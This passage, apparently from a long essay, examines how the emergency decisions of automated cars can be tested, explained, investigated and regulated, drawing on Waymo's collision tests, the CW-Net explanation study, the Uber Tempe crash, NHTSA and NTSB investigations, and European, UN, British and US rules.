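The runs with two vans show that this car tends to stay in its lane even when both crashes are alike. With a cyclist in its lane, it stays there in 30 runs out of 100 instead of 80, a difference of 50 percentage points with a 95% margin of error of about 12. The car still hits the cyclist in those 30 runs, but a tester who tried only the last arrangement might conclude that it always spares cyclists.

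Even the zero in the table is weaker evidence than it looks. If the car hits the cyclist with probability p in each run, the chance of seeing no hits in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 100 runs without a hit, the true hit rate could still be as high as about 3%. To lower that limit to 0.1%, the tester would need about 3,000 runs without a hit.

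The approximation fails for very small n, so the exact formula is needed. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) describes a test for finished vehicles that runs each case three times and counts any collision as a failure. By the exact formula, three runs without a collision are compatible with a collision rate of up to 63% in that case. The whole assessment is much harder to pass by luck because a vehicle has to pass every case, but it provides little evidence about any single emergency.

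The same arithmetic applies to driving on real roads. At 99% confidence, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.6. Goodall cites a calculation that an automated car would need to drive 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show that it has fewer fatal crashes than human drivers.

The counts in the table show which object the car prefers to hit, but not how much worse it treats the other one. To estimate that, the tester can vary the odds. Suppose the car can either hit a parked van or drive through a gap beside a cyclist, who sometimes wobbles into it. The tester controls how often he does so:

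| Chance that the cyclist enters the gap | Car takes the gap | Car hits the van |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 97 | 3 |
| 5% | 88 | 12 |
| 10% | 51 | 49 |
| 20% | 9 | 91 |

The car is roughly indifferent when the chance of hitting the cyclist is 10%, so at this speed it behaves as if hitting the cyclist were ten times as bad as hitting the van. But the test can't show whether the car weighs the two crashes this way, because it would make the same choices if it estimated a 10% chance as 5% and treated hitting the cyclist as 20 times as bad.

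It's also hard to change only the victim. A van is wider than a cyclist, reflects more of the laser scanner's light and moves differently, so a car may swerve towards the cyclist just because there is more room on that side. The tester can reduce this problem by blocking the same width of road in every run, or by changing the label that the planner receives without changing the simulated object.

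The number of tests also grows quickly. Ten kinds of object make 45 pairs, or 90 arrangements if each object appears on both sides. Running each arrangement 100 times at each of five speeds takes 45,000 runs, which is feasible in simulation but hardly on a test track.

### Waymo's collision tests

Waymo already runs thousands of simulated emergencies, but mainly to test whether its car avoids collisions. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes scenarios in which the car has to respond to another road user's surprising behavior. Waymo compares the result with that of a simulated human driver called NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on the conflict").

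NIEON represents a driver who is sober and always watching the danger, which makes it better than any real driver over time, since everyone looks away sometimes. Its response time depends on how quickly the danger develops and is based on data from human drivers. The software then tries three responses (braking alone, swerving left and swerving right) and keeps the one with the best outcome. A real driver would have to pick one without knowing how the others would turn out.

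Before starting driverless service in San Francisco and central Phoenix, Waymo tested its software in more than 13,000 scenarios, 48% of which involved pedestrians or cyclists. The company divided the scenarios into 35 groups by the type of conflict and the other road user. The software had to do at least as well as NIEON in every group, on both collisions and serious-injury events, so good results with vehicles could not make up for bad results with pedestrians. It met this requirement in all 35 groups.

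Kusano and colleagues also gave NIEON faster responses in the scenarios with pedestrians and cyclists, partly because collisions with people outside vehicles are more likely to be severe. The car therefore has to meet a higher standard in those scenarios. This makes the test depend partly on a judgment about whom to protect, although it doesn't specify what the car should hit.

The definition of a serious-injury event sets different thresholds for different road users. A collision between vehicles counts if the estimated chance of serious injury is at least 5%. The threshold is 1.5% for a child on foot and 10% for other pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. The child's threshold is low because the injury model didn't take pedestrians' age into account. A 7% chance of serious injury counts in a collision between two cars but not when a car hits an adult pedestrian. The collision with the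 pedestrian would still be included in the total number of collisions.

A regulator will learn little from these results about what the car does when it can't avoid a collision. Kusano and colleagues saw limited use in adding many scenarios in which NIEON can't avoid a collision, because the car and NIEON would have the same outcome. That is reasonable if the only question is whether a collision happens, but two drivers who both crash can hit different people at different speeds.

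The tests also leave out the risk that, when a car swerves into the next lane, someone who wasn't part of the original conflict runs into it. A car that swerved around a fallen cyclist and into the path of a motorcyclist could therefore look better in the results than one that braked.

Collision counts alone can mislead, as one Waymo software update shows. The older version braked lightly and passed close to a crossing pedestrian, while the new one braked earlier and harder. The new version still met the standard but had more simulated collisions in that group of scenarios. Waymo's engineers looked at the individual runs and judged the new behaviour more cautious. They may well have been right, but an inspector who saw only the totals would have preferred the older version.

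Scanlon (2026) reports a direct comparison of the Waymo Driver and NIEON in 16 simulated conflicts. The Waymo Driver prevented 12 of the collisions and NIEON prevented 10, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The Waymo Driver reduced the risk of serious injury by 93%, compared with 84% for NIEON. Kusano and colleagues had already cited the 84% figure in 2022, for reconstructions of fatal crashes, so these results are probably older than the publication date suggests.

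In June, Waymo (2026) introduced ReD ("Reference Driver"), a successor to NIEON. ReD selects a manoeuvre itself, without NIEON's advantage of trying three responses and keeping the best. It can also model a driver who slows down before a conflict begins, which makes it more useful for questions such as whether the car in Santa Monica should have been going slower beside the queue.

*Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated driver that keeps predicting how the situation will develop. When events make its current plan look bad, it accumulates evidence against the plan, and once the evidence reaches a threshold, it looks for a new one.

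In one run, the driver was following another vehicle at 15 metres per second when that vehicle braked hard. The driver took 0.6 seconds to perceive the braking and another 0.6 to accumulate enough evidence to change its plan. Moving its foot between the pedals took 0.2 more, so it began to brake after 1.4 seconds.

The model also reproduces some human failures. When an oncoming vehicle drifted into the driver's lane at a medium angle, most people in a driving simulator hit it, and so did the model in 82% of runs. When the model evaluated ten times as many plans, this fell to 52%. A car can therefore do better than a realistic human driver and still hit a vehicle that a better planner would have avoided.

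Schumann and colleagues specified ReD's research model to favor keeping its speed, staying in its lane and avoiding harsh braking or steering. They also specified it to favor avoiding collisions or reducing their severity, measured by impact speed. If the model has to leave its lane, it favors entering the oncoming lane over leaving the road. All three scenarios in the study involved another vehicle, so the results don't show how the model would choose between hitting a vehicle and hitting a pedestrian. Waymo has released the research code for non-commercial use, so outside researchers could test this.

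### Explanations and causes

Behavioural tests show what a car does but not why, and the reason matters when an inspector wants to predict what it will do in an untested situation. Goodall hoped rule extraction could help explain the car's decisions. One way to do this is to run the network on many situations, record its decisions and fit if-then rules to them. Goodall warned that the rules don't represent every decision accurately and that some are too complicated to be much help.

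Rare emergencies make the accuracy problem worse. If the extracted rules match the network in 99.9% of a million recorded moments, they fail to match it in 1,000. If the recordings contain 100 unavoidable collisions, the rules could be wrong about all of them and still have the same overall score. An inspector should therefore check how well the rules match the network in emergencies, not in driving as a whole.

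Researchers at MIT and the robotaxi company Motional took a different approach with a system called the Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net), described in *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2024). A version of the study appeared in *Nature* in September 2026.

CW-Net sits in the middle of a driving network and turns the network's internal signals into concepts such as "close to cyclist" or "approaching stopped vehicle". The last part of the planner has to use these concepts to choose a path, and the car displays them as it drives. According to MIT AeroAstro's *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, the researchers trained CW-Net on 130 million labelled examples and trained it to copy the original planner's decisions. Kenny and colleagues found that CW-Net changed measures of driving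 performance by less than 1%.

The researchers tried it on a real car with a safety driver. In one test, the car kept stopping near a traffic cone, and the driver assumed the cone was the cause. The display showed that the planner was responding to a stopped vehicle that wasn't there. When the researchers took the cone away, the car still stopped.

In another test, the car stopped whenever it came near a cyclist, and the driver assumed that the planner was responding to the cyclist. CW-Net showed that the planner had chosen a path that would have hit the cyclist, and that a backup emergency-braking system had stopped the car. After learning this, the driver took more care around cyclists. The researchers also ran a simulation study with 120 people, in which the explanations helped participants predict what the car would do.

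These results help an inspector because the car's behaviour alone was misleading in both cases. But the road tests cover only a few situations, and Tomov (2026) notes in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* that Motional used an earlier experimental planner with known gaps. A better planner might make fewer such mistakes, but those it did make might be harder to spot.

An explanation is faithful if it gives the actual cause of the action, but many explanations are only plausible. *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (Braoui, Bouali and Farhi, 2026) presents a simulated car in which a reinforcement-learning policy controls the speed. When the car doesn't do what the passenger asked, a language model receives the traffic situation, the request and the car's action, and writes a reason in ordinary language.

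The language model has no access to the driving policy's internal workings. Suppose the passenger asks to go faster, but the car slows down with a pedestrian 20 metres ahead and another car 15 metres ahead. The language model's explanation may mention the pedestrian even if the policy reacted only to the other car. If the policy slowed down because of a fault, the language model could still produce a plausible reason. Braoui and colleagues wanted clear and reassuring explanations for passengers, which is sensible for a taxi ride, but an inspector needs to know why the car actually slowed down.

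CW-Net's explanations are more likely to be faithful because its concepts help determine the path. Tomov goes further and writes that if the car brakes, "it's because a given concept triggered it". That wasn't true in the cyclist test, where the backup system braked the car. CW-Net can explain the planner's decisions, but the planner doesn't always control the car. The parked-car case, one of the three road cases, also used a less faithful version of CW-Net that explains the planner's decisions after the fact.

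A concept can also control the car without matching its label. In the 2024 preprint, CW-Net's mean accuracy across concepts was 54%. The signal labelled "close to cyclist" may therefore respond to things other than cyclists, or miss some cyclists. The explanation can still be useful, because the researchers needed to know about a false "stopped vehicle" signal. But an inspector can't assume the display describes the road accurately.

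Researchers can test whether an explanation is faithful by changing the supposed cause and seeing whether the action changes. Removing the cone showed that the driver's explanation was wrong, but it didn't prove that CW-Net's was right, because something else might have made the car stop. A stronger test would be to switch off only the "stopped vehicle" signal inside the planner. If the car then drove on, that would show the signal was needed to make it stop.

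This test can fail when either of two causes would be enough to produce an action. If a car stops for a pedestrian and a red light, removing the pedestrian won't make it go, even though it would have stopped for her alone. The tester has to remove each cause separately and then both together. Testing every combination in an emergency with a dozen road users could take thousands of runs.

### Reading the specification

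If the car has an explicit value function, an inspector can read it. Gros, Kester and colleagues think this is a strong reason to write one, because removing bad examples from a trained network's data may disrupt other things it has learned (*Addressing ethical challenges in automated vehicles*, 2024). They propose combining neural networks with written goals that the public helps to choose.

They also argue that learning systems need a goal function anyway. But they use the term to include measures such as how closely the car matches a human driver, and those measures don't contain scores for different crashes that an inspector could read.

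Even a complete list of scores can't show how the car will behave, because neural networks usually supply the other numbers in the calculation. Suppose the list gives 1,000 for hitting a pedestrian and 100 for hitting a parked van. The car should then hit the van rather than accept more than a 10% chance of hitting the pedestrian. At night, however, its prediction network estimates only half the true chance of hitting people in dark clothes. The car will accept a true risk of up to 20% to them, as if the list had given them a score of 500. In general,

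$$\text{weight in practice} = \text{written weight} \times \frac{\text{estimated probability}}{\text{true probability}}$$

Nobody reading the list would find this error. A behavioural test would reveal the weight of 500 but not where it came from. An inspector who has both the list and the test result can compare them, then repeat the test with the simulator's true probabilities in place of the network's estimates. If the car now behaves as though the weight were 1,000, the fault is in perception or prediction; otherwise, the planner isn't using the listed weight.

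How well the list predicts the car's behavior also depends on when the car uses it. A planner that calculates the scores while driving will follow them as closely as its estimates allow. If engineers used the scores only as a reward in training, the network may have learned different trade-offs, especially for crashes it rarely encountered. The trade-offs implied by the reward are then evidence of what the engineers encouraged, but the inspector still has to test what the car learned.

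### A hidden preference for passengers

Goodall worried that a network's hidden bias towards passengers would show up only in long-term crash trends, which would take a very long time to emerge. Suppose an impartial car protects its passengers in half of the crashes where it has to choose between them and someone outside, and a biased car does so in three quarters. Investigators would need about 30 such crashes to have a good chance of telling the two cars apart. If one happens every 50 million miles, they would have to wait for 1.5 billion miles of driving, more than seven times the 200 million driverless miles in Waymo's 2026 post, and the software would have changed many times by then.

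Ordinary safety tests might not reveal the bias either. If a reference driver hits 30 people in 100 conflicts with pedestrians, an impartial car that hits 10 and a car that favours its passengers and hits 20 both pass, because both do better than the reference driver. Li and Okhrin's "selfish" policy, which made other people safer too, shows this is a realistic concern.

An explicit value function helps an inspector find bias only if the bias is in the function itself. A maker could publish a formula that counts everyone equally and then use an injury model that doubles every estimate of harm to passengers. The car would behave as if everyone else counted half as much. This could also happen by accident, for example if the maker had good crash data for its own cars and poor data for cyclists.

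Explanations have a similar weakness. The maker usually chooses which concepts a system like CW-Net can display. If the list includes "close to barrier" but nothing about passengers, a car that reacts strongly to barriers could swerve in a way that protects its passengers at a cyclist's expense, and the display would show nothing about the passengers. A language model that explains the swerve from outside the driving system would probably just describe the barrier as a danger.

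Paired tests are the best way to find this bias because they don't depend on how the manufacturer describes the system. In one test, the car could have to choose between hitting a cyclist and hitting a barrier, with a 10% chance of seriously injuring its own passenger if it hits the barrier. In the matching test, the car can avoid the cyclist only through a collision that gives the driver of another car the same 10% chance of serious injury and leaves its own passenger unhurt. If the car hits the cyclist 60 times out of 100 to protect its passenger, but only 20 times out of 100 to protect the other driver, it is favouring its passenger. The tester would have to match the manoeuvres and the cyclist's risk as closely as possible, and use an injury model that didn't come from the manufacturer.

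An empty car makes an even simpler test. With no passengers to protect, an impartial car should hit a barrier rather than a cyclist. If it hits the cyclist as often as it does with four people aboard, it may be avoiding damage to itself, or it may be failing to detect that it's empty. Either fault would be worth fixing in a robotaxi, which often drives without passengers.

A dishonest maker could still try to write software that recognises the test, as Volkswagen did with diesel cars that reduced their emissions when they detected a laboratory test. Inspectors can make this harder by choosing the scenarios themselves, keeping them secret until the test, and running the same software that the company uses on the road.

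## Who answers for the car's choice

An inspector who finds that a car favours its passengers still has to establish who is responsible. When a human driver swerves into a cyclist to avoid a van, courts generally allow for how little time she had to think. Designers can't use the same excuse, because they had months to consult colleagues and test the car's behaviour in a simulator. In 2017 an ethics commission appointed by Germany's transport ministry published 20 rules for automated driving. The commission concluded that responsibility moves from the driver to the companies that make and operate the technology, and to the public bodies that decide how it may be used.

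If an engineer wrote a rule that hitting a pedestrian is ten times as bad as hitting a van, a court can ask who chose that ratio and why. In a trained car, perhaps nobody chose a ratio, but people still chose the training data, the reward and the tests the car had to pass before release. A company that set the same penalty for hitting a child as for hitting a bollard would have little basis for denying responsibility if the car treated them alike.

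It's harder to show which of these choices caused a particular crash. Suppose a worker labelled some cyclists as motorcycles in the training data, an engineer set a weak collision penalty, and a manager approved the release after tests that included no cyclists. All three mistakes may have contributed, but it's hard to show that avoiding a particular one would have prevented the crash.

### What investigators reconstructed in Tempe

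On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its driving software killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk. The safety driver was streaming a television show on her phone. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) sets out how the software classified Herzberg and where it predicted she would go:

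| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
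| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

Each time the software reclassified the woman, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it kept treating her as a new object even though she was walking steadily across the road. The software also had no way to assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing the road away from a crosswalk. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times and its safety drivers had sometimes met people crossing there, so the NTSB thought the company should have anticipated the risk.

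Uber had also written rules for emergency braking. The software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or increasing the braking faster than 5 metres per second cubed. It then delayed braking for one second, in case the danger was a false alarm or the safety driver took over. After that, the car braked within those limits if doing so could still prevent the collision; otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed gradually. It never braked as hard as it could just to make a collision less severe.

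That last rule is a value judgment. Once the software predicted that the car could not avoid a collision, hitting someone at 39 mph counted as no worse than hitting her at 20 mph. Uber used the one-second delay because false alarms could cause extreme, dangerous manoeuvres, but this doesn't justify ignoring impact speed when the danger is real.

Because Uber had written these limits down, anyone can estimate their effect. The recorded speeds put the car about 22 metres from Herzberg when the one-second delay began. It was travelling at 43 mph and hit her at 39. If it had braked at 7 metres per second squared from that moment, it would have hit her at about 18 mph. Removing the delay alone would have reduced the impact speed only to roughly 30 to 35 mph, because Uber also limited how fast the braking could build up.

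If the car had started braking 3.9 seconds before the impact, when it was about 74 metres away, it could have stopped in time by slowing at only 2.7 metres per second squared. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changes, and to brake to reduce the severity of a crash. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told the NTSB that the new software would have identified Herzberg correctly and started controlled braking more than four seconds before the impact.

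The NTSB's investigators could explain what the software did with a label better than why it chose that label, even though the system had many written rules. Classifiers like this are usually trained networks, and the investigators could list every change of label but attributed the failure only to the general difficulty of identifying objects.

The NTSB named the safety driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor safety culture, Herzberg's crossing while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight as contributing factors. The agency doesn't assign blame, and US law bars its reports from civil suits for damages. Prosecutors charged only the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family, and nobody had to defend the car's one-second delay in a criminal trial. The written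 rules did make it possible to identify and correct the design faults.

### What the records of learned systems show

The closest recent comparison is a federal investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that requires the driver to stay attentive. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (March 2026) summarizes nine crashes, one of them fatal. FSD relies on cameras and is supposed to detect when glare or something in the air, such as dust, has degraded the cameras' view, and to warn the driver. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, it either failed to detect this or warned the driver too late. In the additional crashes found in Tesla's responses, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

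NHTSA could not establish how often this had happened. Tesla told the agency that limitations in its data and labelling prevented it from uniformly identifying crashes that occurred with FSD engaged, and NHTSA believes some crashes may have gone unreported as a result. Seven months after the fatal crash of November 2023, Tesla filed its report on the crash, and the next day it began developing an update to the detection system. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

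NHTSA's two-page summary has no timeline like the one for the Tempe crash, and it doesn't explain why the software lost track of the vehicles ahead. This is only partly because FSD is a learned system. The Tempe report was the final account of one crash after 20 months of work, while the summary covers a possible defect in about 2.4 million cars, which NHTSA then opened a deeper investigation into. Tesla also introduced its end-to-end version of FSD around the start of 2024, so the fatal crash probably involved older software with more hand-written parts. Still, the Tempe investigators could identify rules that an engineer could delete, whereas Tesla could only estimate which crashes an update might have affected.

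Investigators can settle some questions from simpler records, without explaining the network. In June 2026, a Tesla crashed into a house in Katy, Texas, at more than 70 mph and killed a woman inside. *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (Condon, 2026) reports that the driver had told police FSD was on. The preliminary findings in the NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026) confirm that it was, but the car's data also showed that he had overridden FSD by pressing the accelerator all the way down.

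Waymo's cars raise a different problem, because a person sometimes helps them decide. In January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. The car then sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Nobody was hurt. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes this exchange in detail, but doesn't report how confident the software was before the question was sent or what the car would have done without an answer. The worker made an obvious mistake, but Waymo designed the system so that one wrong answer could override a correct decision to stop.

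The law the car broke is explicit, but a written rule is of little use if the car, or the person advising it, can't tell when the rule applies. A month before this incident, Waymo had recalled 3,067 cars for a software update because its cars kept passing school buses. International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) reported in November that regulators were investigating whether the fix had worked.

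For the Santa Monica crash, the NTSB has so far published the car's speed and path, but not when the software first detected the girl. The crash happened in a 25 mph school zone, about 40 feet beyond the end of a 15 mph zone. The car was going 17 mph, which was within the limit, so we can't tell from the traffic rules alone whether it was cautious enough. This account and the one from Austin are preliminary, and the final reports may explain much more. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expects the final school bus report to take 12 to 24 months.

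Investigators also depend on outsiders to notice problems. NHTSA opened its first school bus investigation because of a media report about a Waymo in Atlanta (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*). In September 2026, a petitioner alleged that Tesla's robotaxis were speeding in school zones, and the evidence described in NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) consists of links to three videos.

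Even when a company reports a crash, the public may not learn why it happened. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) reports that two Teslas had been stationary in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged, and that Tesla redacted the reasons from its federal filings. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) raises the same concern about redacted records. A written value function would make a car easier to understand, but it wouldn't help the public scrutinize the car if the company could redact the function too.

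### What the law requires

Germany has come closest to writing a ranking of harms into law. Its ethics commission put human life first and wanted cars to accept damage to animals or property if this prevented injury to people. It prohibited distinguishing between people by age, sex, or physical or mental condition, as well as offsetting one victim against another. But it thought programming a car to reduce the total number of injuries might be justifiable. It doubted that anyone could write general rules for a true choice between one life and another.

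Germany's 2021 autonomous driving law made part of this binding. It requires driverless cars to have an accident-avoidance system designed to prevent and reduce harm. If some harm is unavoidable, the system must consider the importance of what it could harm, with human life as the highest priority. If it can't avoid endangering one person or another, it may not give either more weight because of personal traits.

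The European Union's Regulation 2022/1426, which covers the approval of fully automated vehicles, similarly bans weighing people by personal traits. It also forbids makers to value the lives of people outside the car less than the lives of those inside it. That seems to rule out a w below 1 in the formula from the bridge example when lives are at stake. Under the regulation, makers should also take the vulnerability of road users into account.

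These bans would rule out the goal function that Gros and colleagues fitted to their survey, at least in choices between lives, because it weights the victim's age heavily. They would probably also stop a car from choosing its victim using Goodall's figures on how age and sex affect the risk of death. It's less clear whether wearing a helmet counts as a personal trait.

Regulation 157, the main UN rule in force for cars that drive themselves on motorways, doesn't rank harms. The car must not cause any reasonably foreseeable and preventable collision, and it must avoid a collision if it can do so safely without causing another. For some scenarios, such as another vehicle cutting in, the regulation includes a model of an attentive human driver to show which collisions are preventable. A broader UN regulation on automated driving systems, which the UN's vehicle-standards forum scheduled for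 a vote in June 2026, relies on a safety case, audits of the maker and monitoring after release.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 also sets a performance standard by requiring the government to write safety principles intended to make self-driving cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Each authorised car must have a company responsible for how it drives, and the person in the driving seat is generally immune from prosecution for the way the car drives itself. Giving regulators false safety information, or withholding safety information from them, can be a crime. The government plans to bring the full system into force in 2027.

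The United States has no federal test of how a driverless car makes decisions. Makers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal standards, most of which concern equipment such as brakes and mirrors. Companies must report certain crashes to NHTSA, which can order a recall if it finds a safety defect. In September 2026, the agency began to examine how Tesla had certified the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals. It is looking at how far Tesla relied on deciding that some standards don't apply to such a car, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026).

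State rules vary. California requires a permit and a device that stores at least 30 seconds of sensor data from before a collision. Since July 2026, police there have been able to issue a notice to the company when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. At the time of Herzberg's death, Arizona required companies that tested with nobody in the car to declare in writing that they complied with the rules. The NTSB found that the state had no process for checking these statements. Uber didn't have to file one, because its car had a safety driver.

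| Rules | Ordering of harms | Test or performance standard | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 2021 law | Human life first, no weighting by personal traits | Approval of the car and its operating area | Position, speed, software status and other data from accidents and near-accidents |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | No weighting by personal traits, people outside not ranked below occupants | Scenario tests and a safety audit | Event data and reports from the maker |
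| UN Regulation 157 | None | No foreseeable and preventable collisions | Log of events such as emergency manoeuvres |
| Britain, 2024 Act | None in the Act | At least as safe as a careful and competent driver | Set when the government authorises a car |
| US federal rules | None | Self-certification to vehicle standards | Crash reports |
| California | None | Permit, based on the maker's own tests | 30 seconds of sensor data |

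None of these rules requires a maker to state how much worse one crash is than another. Germany's law comes nearest because it ranks harms, but a ranking doesn't settle how the car should handle probabilities. If human life had absolute priority, the car from the earlier example would have to hit a parked car to avoid a dark shape whenever there was any chance that the shape was a person. The law can't sensibly require that, so the maker has to decide how small a chance the car may ignore.

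A maker could also meet the German requirement with a learned policy and no written numbers if it could show that the policy complies. The paired tests described earlier would be one way to show this.

The records have gaps too. The UN log records that an emergency manoeuvre began, but not which others were possible. Germany's list of data includes the car's speed and acceleration, but not the paths the car rejected. Storing those paths would take little space. A car that considers 64 paths ten times a second and describes each with 20 numbers, such as the estimated chance of hitting each road user, would produce 384,000 numbers in thirty seconds, or about 1.5 megabytes. For an end-to-end car that doesn't score separate paths, investigators would instead need the sensor data and the exact version of the software to rerun the emergency.

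### Written numbers in court

The car described earlier scores hitting a pedestrian at 1,000 and hitting a parked van at 100. If it estimates a 9% chance of hitting a pedestrian by driving on, the expected severity is 90, so it drives on rather than hit the van. If the pedestrian dies, her family's lawyer can show that a score of 2,000 would have made the car hit the van, because 9% of 2,000 is 180. The maker then has to defend the 1,000 in public, and if it can't, an engineer can change the number the same day.

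With a learned policy, the lawyer would have to argue that different data or a different reward would have saved her. Testing that argument may mean training the policy again, and repeated training runs can give very different results, as the experiment with vision-language models showed. Gros and her co-authors say this kind of opacity makes a crash hard to explain in court and to learn from. They want human control to come "before the loop", when people design the system and set its goals.

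Carmakers have good reason to fear putting a dollar value on deaths. In 1973, a General Motors engineer named Edward Ivey valued a life at $200,000, multiplied this by 500 deaths a year in fuel-fed fires, and divided the result by 41 million cars to get about $2.40 per car. Lawyers for six people who had been burned in a Chevrolet Malibu used his memo at a trial in 1999, and a Los Angeles jury awarded them $4.9 billion. The judge later cut this to about $1.2 billion. The economist Kip Viscusi found in experiments with mock jurors that they tended to punish companies more heavily if the companies had weighed safety against cost. If jurors react this way, a company that carefully records its trade-offs may pay more in damages than one that never considered them.

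But avoiding an explicit value function gives a maker less protection than it may seem to. A reward function is also a set of written numbers, and a lawyer who obtained it could question them. Reed, Leiman and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics of automated vehicles*, expect claimants to demand access to a car's settings and algorithms whenever losses are large. People who worked on the training data can also become witnesses. In a letter to NHTSA, Senator Markey's office (2026) cited sharp criticism of FSD by former Tesla workers who labelled its videos.

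New European liability rules also give carmakers less to gain from opaque systems. An EU directive that applies to products sold from 9 December 2026 treats software as a product and lets courts order a company to disclose evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. A court can also presume a defect if the technology is so complex that proving one would be excessively difficult, as long as the claimant shows that a defect is likely. A maker that can't explain its network may therefore be worse off than one that can produce a set of numbers and defend them.

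Explicit values seem to improve accountability, mainly by making a car's priorities easier to challenge and correct. They don't ensure that anyone outside the company sees them before a crash. Uber's braking rules were explicit, but they came to public attention only after Herzberg's death. A written severity value also can't settle a case on its own, because the car's estimate of the risk may have been wrong, and only a record of that estimate would show this.

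### Letting governments set the goals

Reed and colleagues, whose group included an employee of Jaguar Land Rover, propose that governments write the value function. An international body such as the UN's road-safety forum would define its form, and a ministry in each country would set the values after public consultation. An elected minister would answer for the result. Carmakers could still compete on comfort or sportiness, but neither they nor the car's owner could change the safety values. Reed and colleagues oppose an "ethical knob" that would let owners choose how much their car protects them, because an owner who chose selfishly might cause a pedestrian's death.

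Reed and colleagues began by asking whether an automated car should ever break the speed limit or mount the pavement. England's law reform commission had put both questions to the public and received 178 responses. Some respondents thought a car should never speed, while others would allow it for a few seconds to finish overtaking safely. Most would let a car mount the pavement as a last resort to avoid a collision, but a minority would never allow it. Reed and colleagues concluded that no list of rules could cover every case, and that a car needs a stated goal to decide when breaking a rule is safer.

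Developers have said that they want clear guidance and would rather not make these decisions themselves. Guidance would help protect them in court, since a maker that used an official number could tell a jury that Parliament chose it and use it to show that the car had acted as society wanted. Under the new EU directive, a company isn't liable if the defect resulted from complying with a legal requirement. In the United States, meeting a federal safety standard generally doesn't prevent people from suing, so the protection there would be weaker unless Congress changed the law.

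Reed and colleagues also argue that a car can't learn such a function, so people must construct it. The evidence from preference learning doesn't support a claim that strong, since models can recover some of people's priorities, although badly so far. Reed and colleagues' democratic argument doesn't depend on that claim, because even if a network could learn a perfect average of public opinion, someone would still need the authority to impose it on people who disagree.

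Countries could set different values, and Reed and colleagues would have cars switch functions at the border. If one country scored hitting a pedestrian at 1,000 and its neighbour scored it at 500, and both scored hitting a parked van at 100, a car crossing from the first country into the second would accept twice as much risk of hitting a pedestrian to avoid hitting a van. Speed limits already change at borders and affect far more lives, which makes this switch seem less arbitrary.

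Politicians may not want to be responsible for such numbers, but governments already put a value on preventing a road death when they decide whether a safer junction is worth building. The US Department of Transportation uses a figure of more than $13 million. A new junction, though, protects people nobody can identify in advance, while a car in an emergency may be choosing between two people it can already detect.

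Germany's constitution could limit the state's power to make these choices. In 2006, the Federal Constitutional Court struck down a law that let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner to save people on the ground, because the law treated the innocent passengers as mere objects. An official table that weighed one bystander's life against two others might fail for the same reason. A government could more safely rank people above property, limit the risk that a car may impose on anyone, and require makers to pass paired tests for bias. Makers would still have to choose the remaining trade-offs, but regulators could require them to disclose those choices before the car goes on the road.
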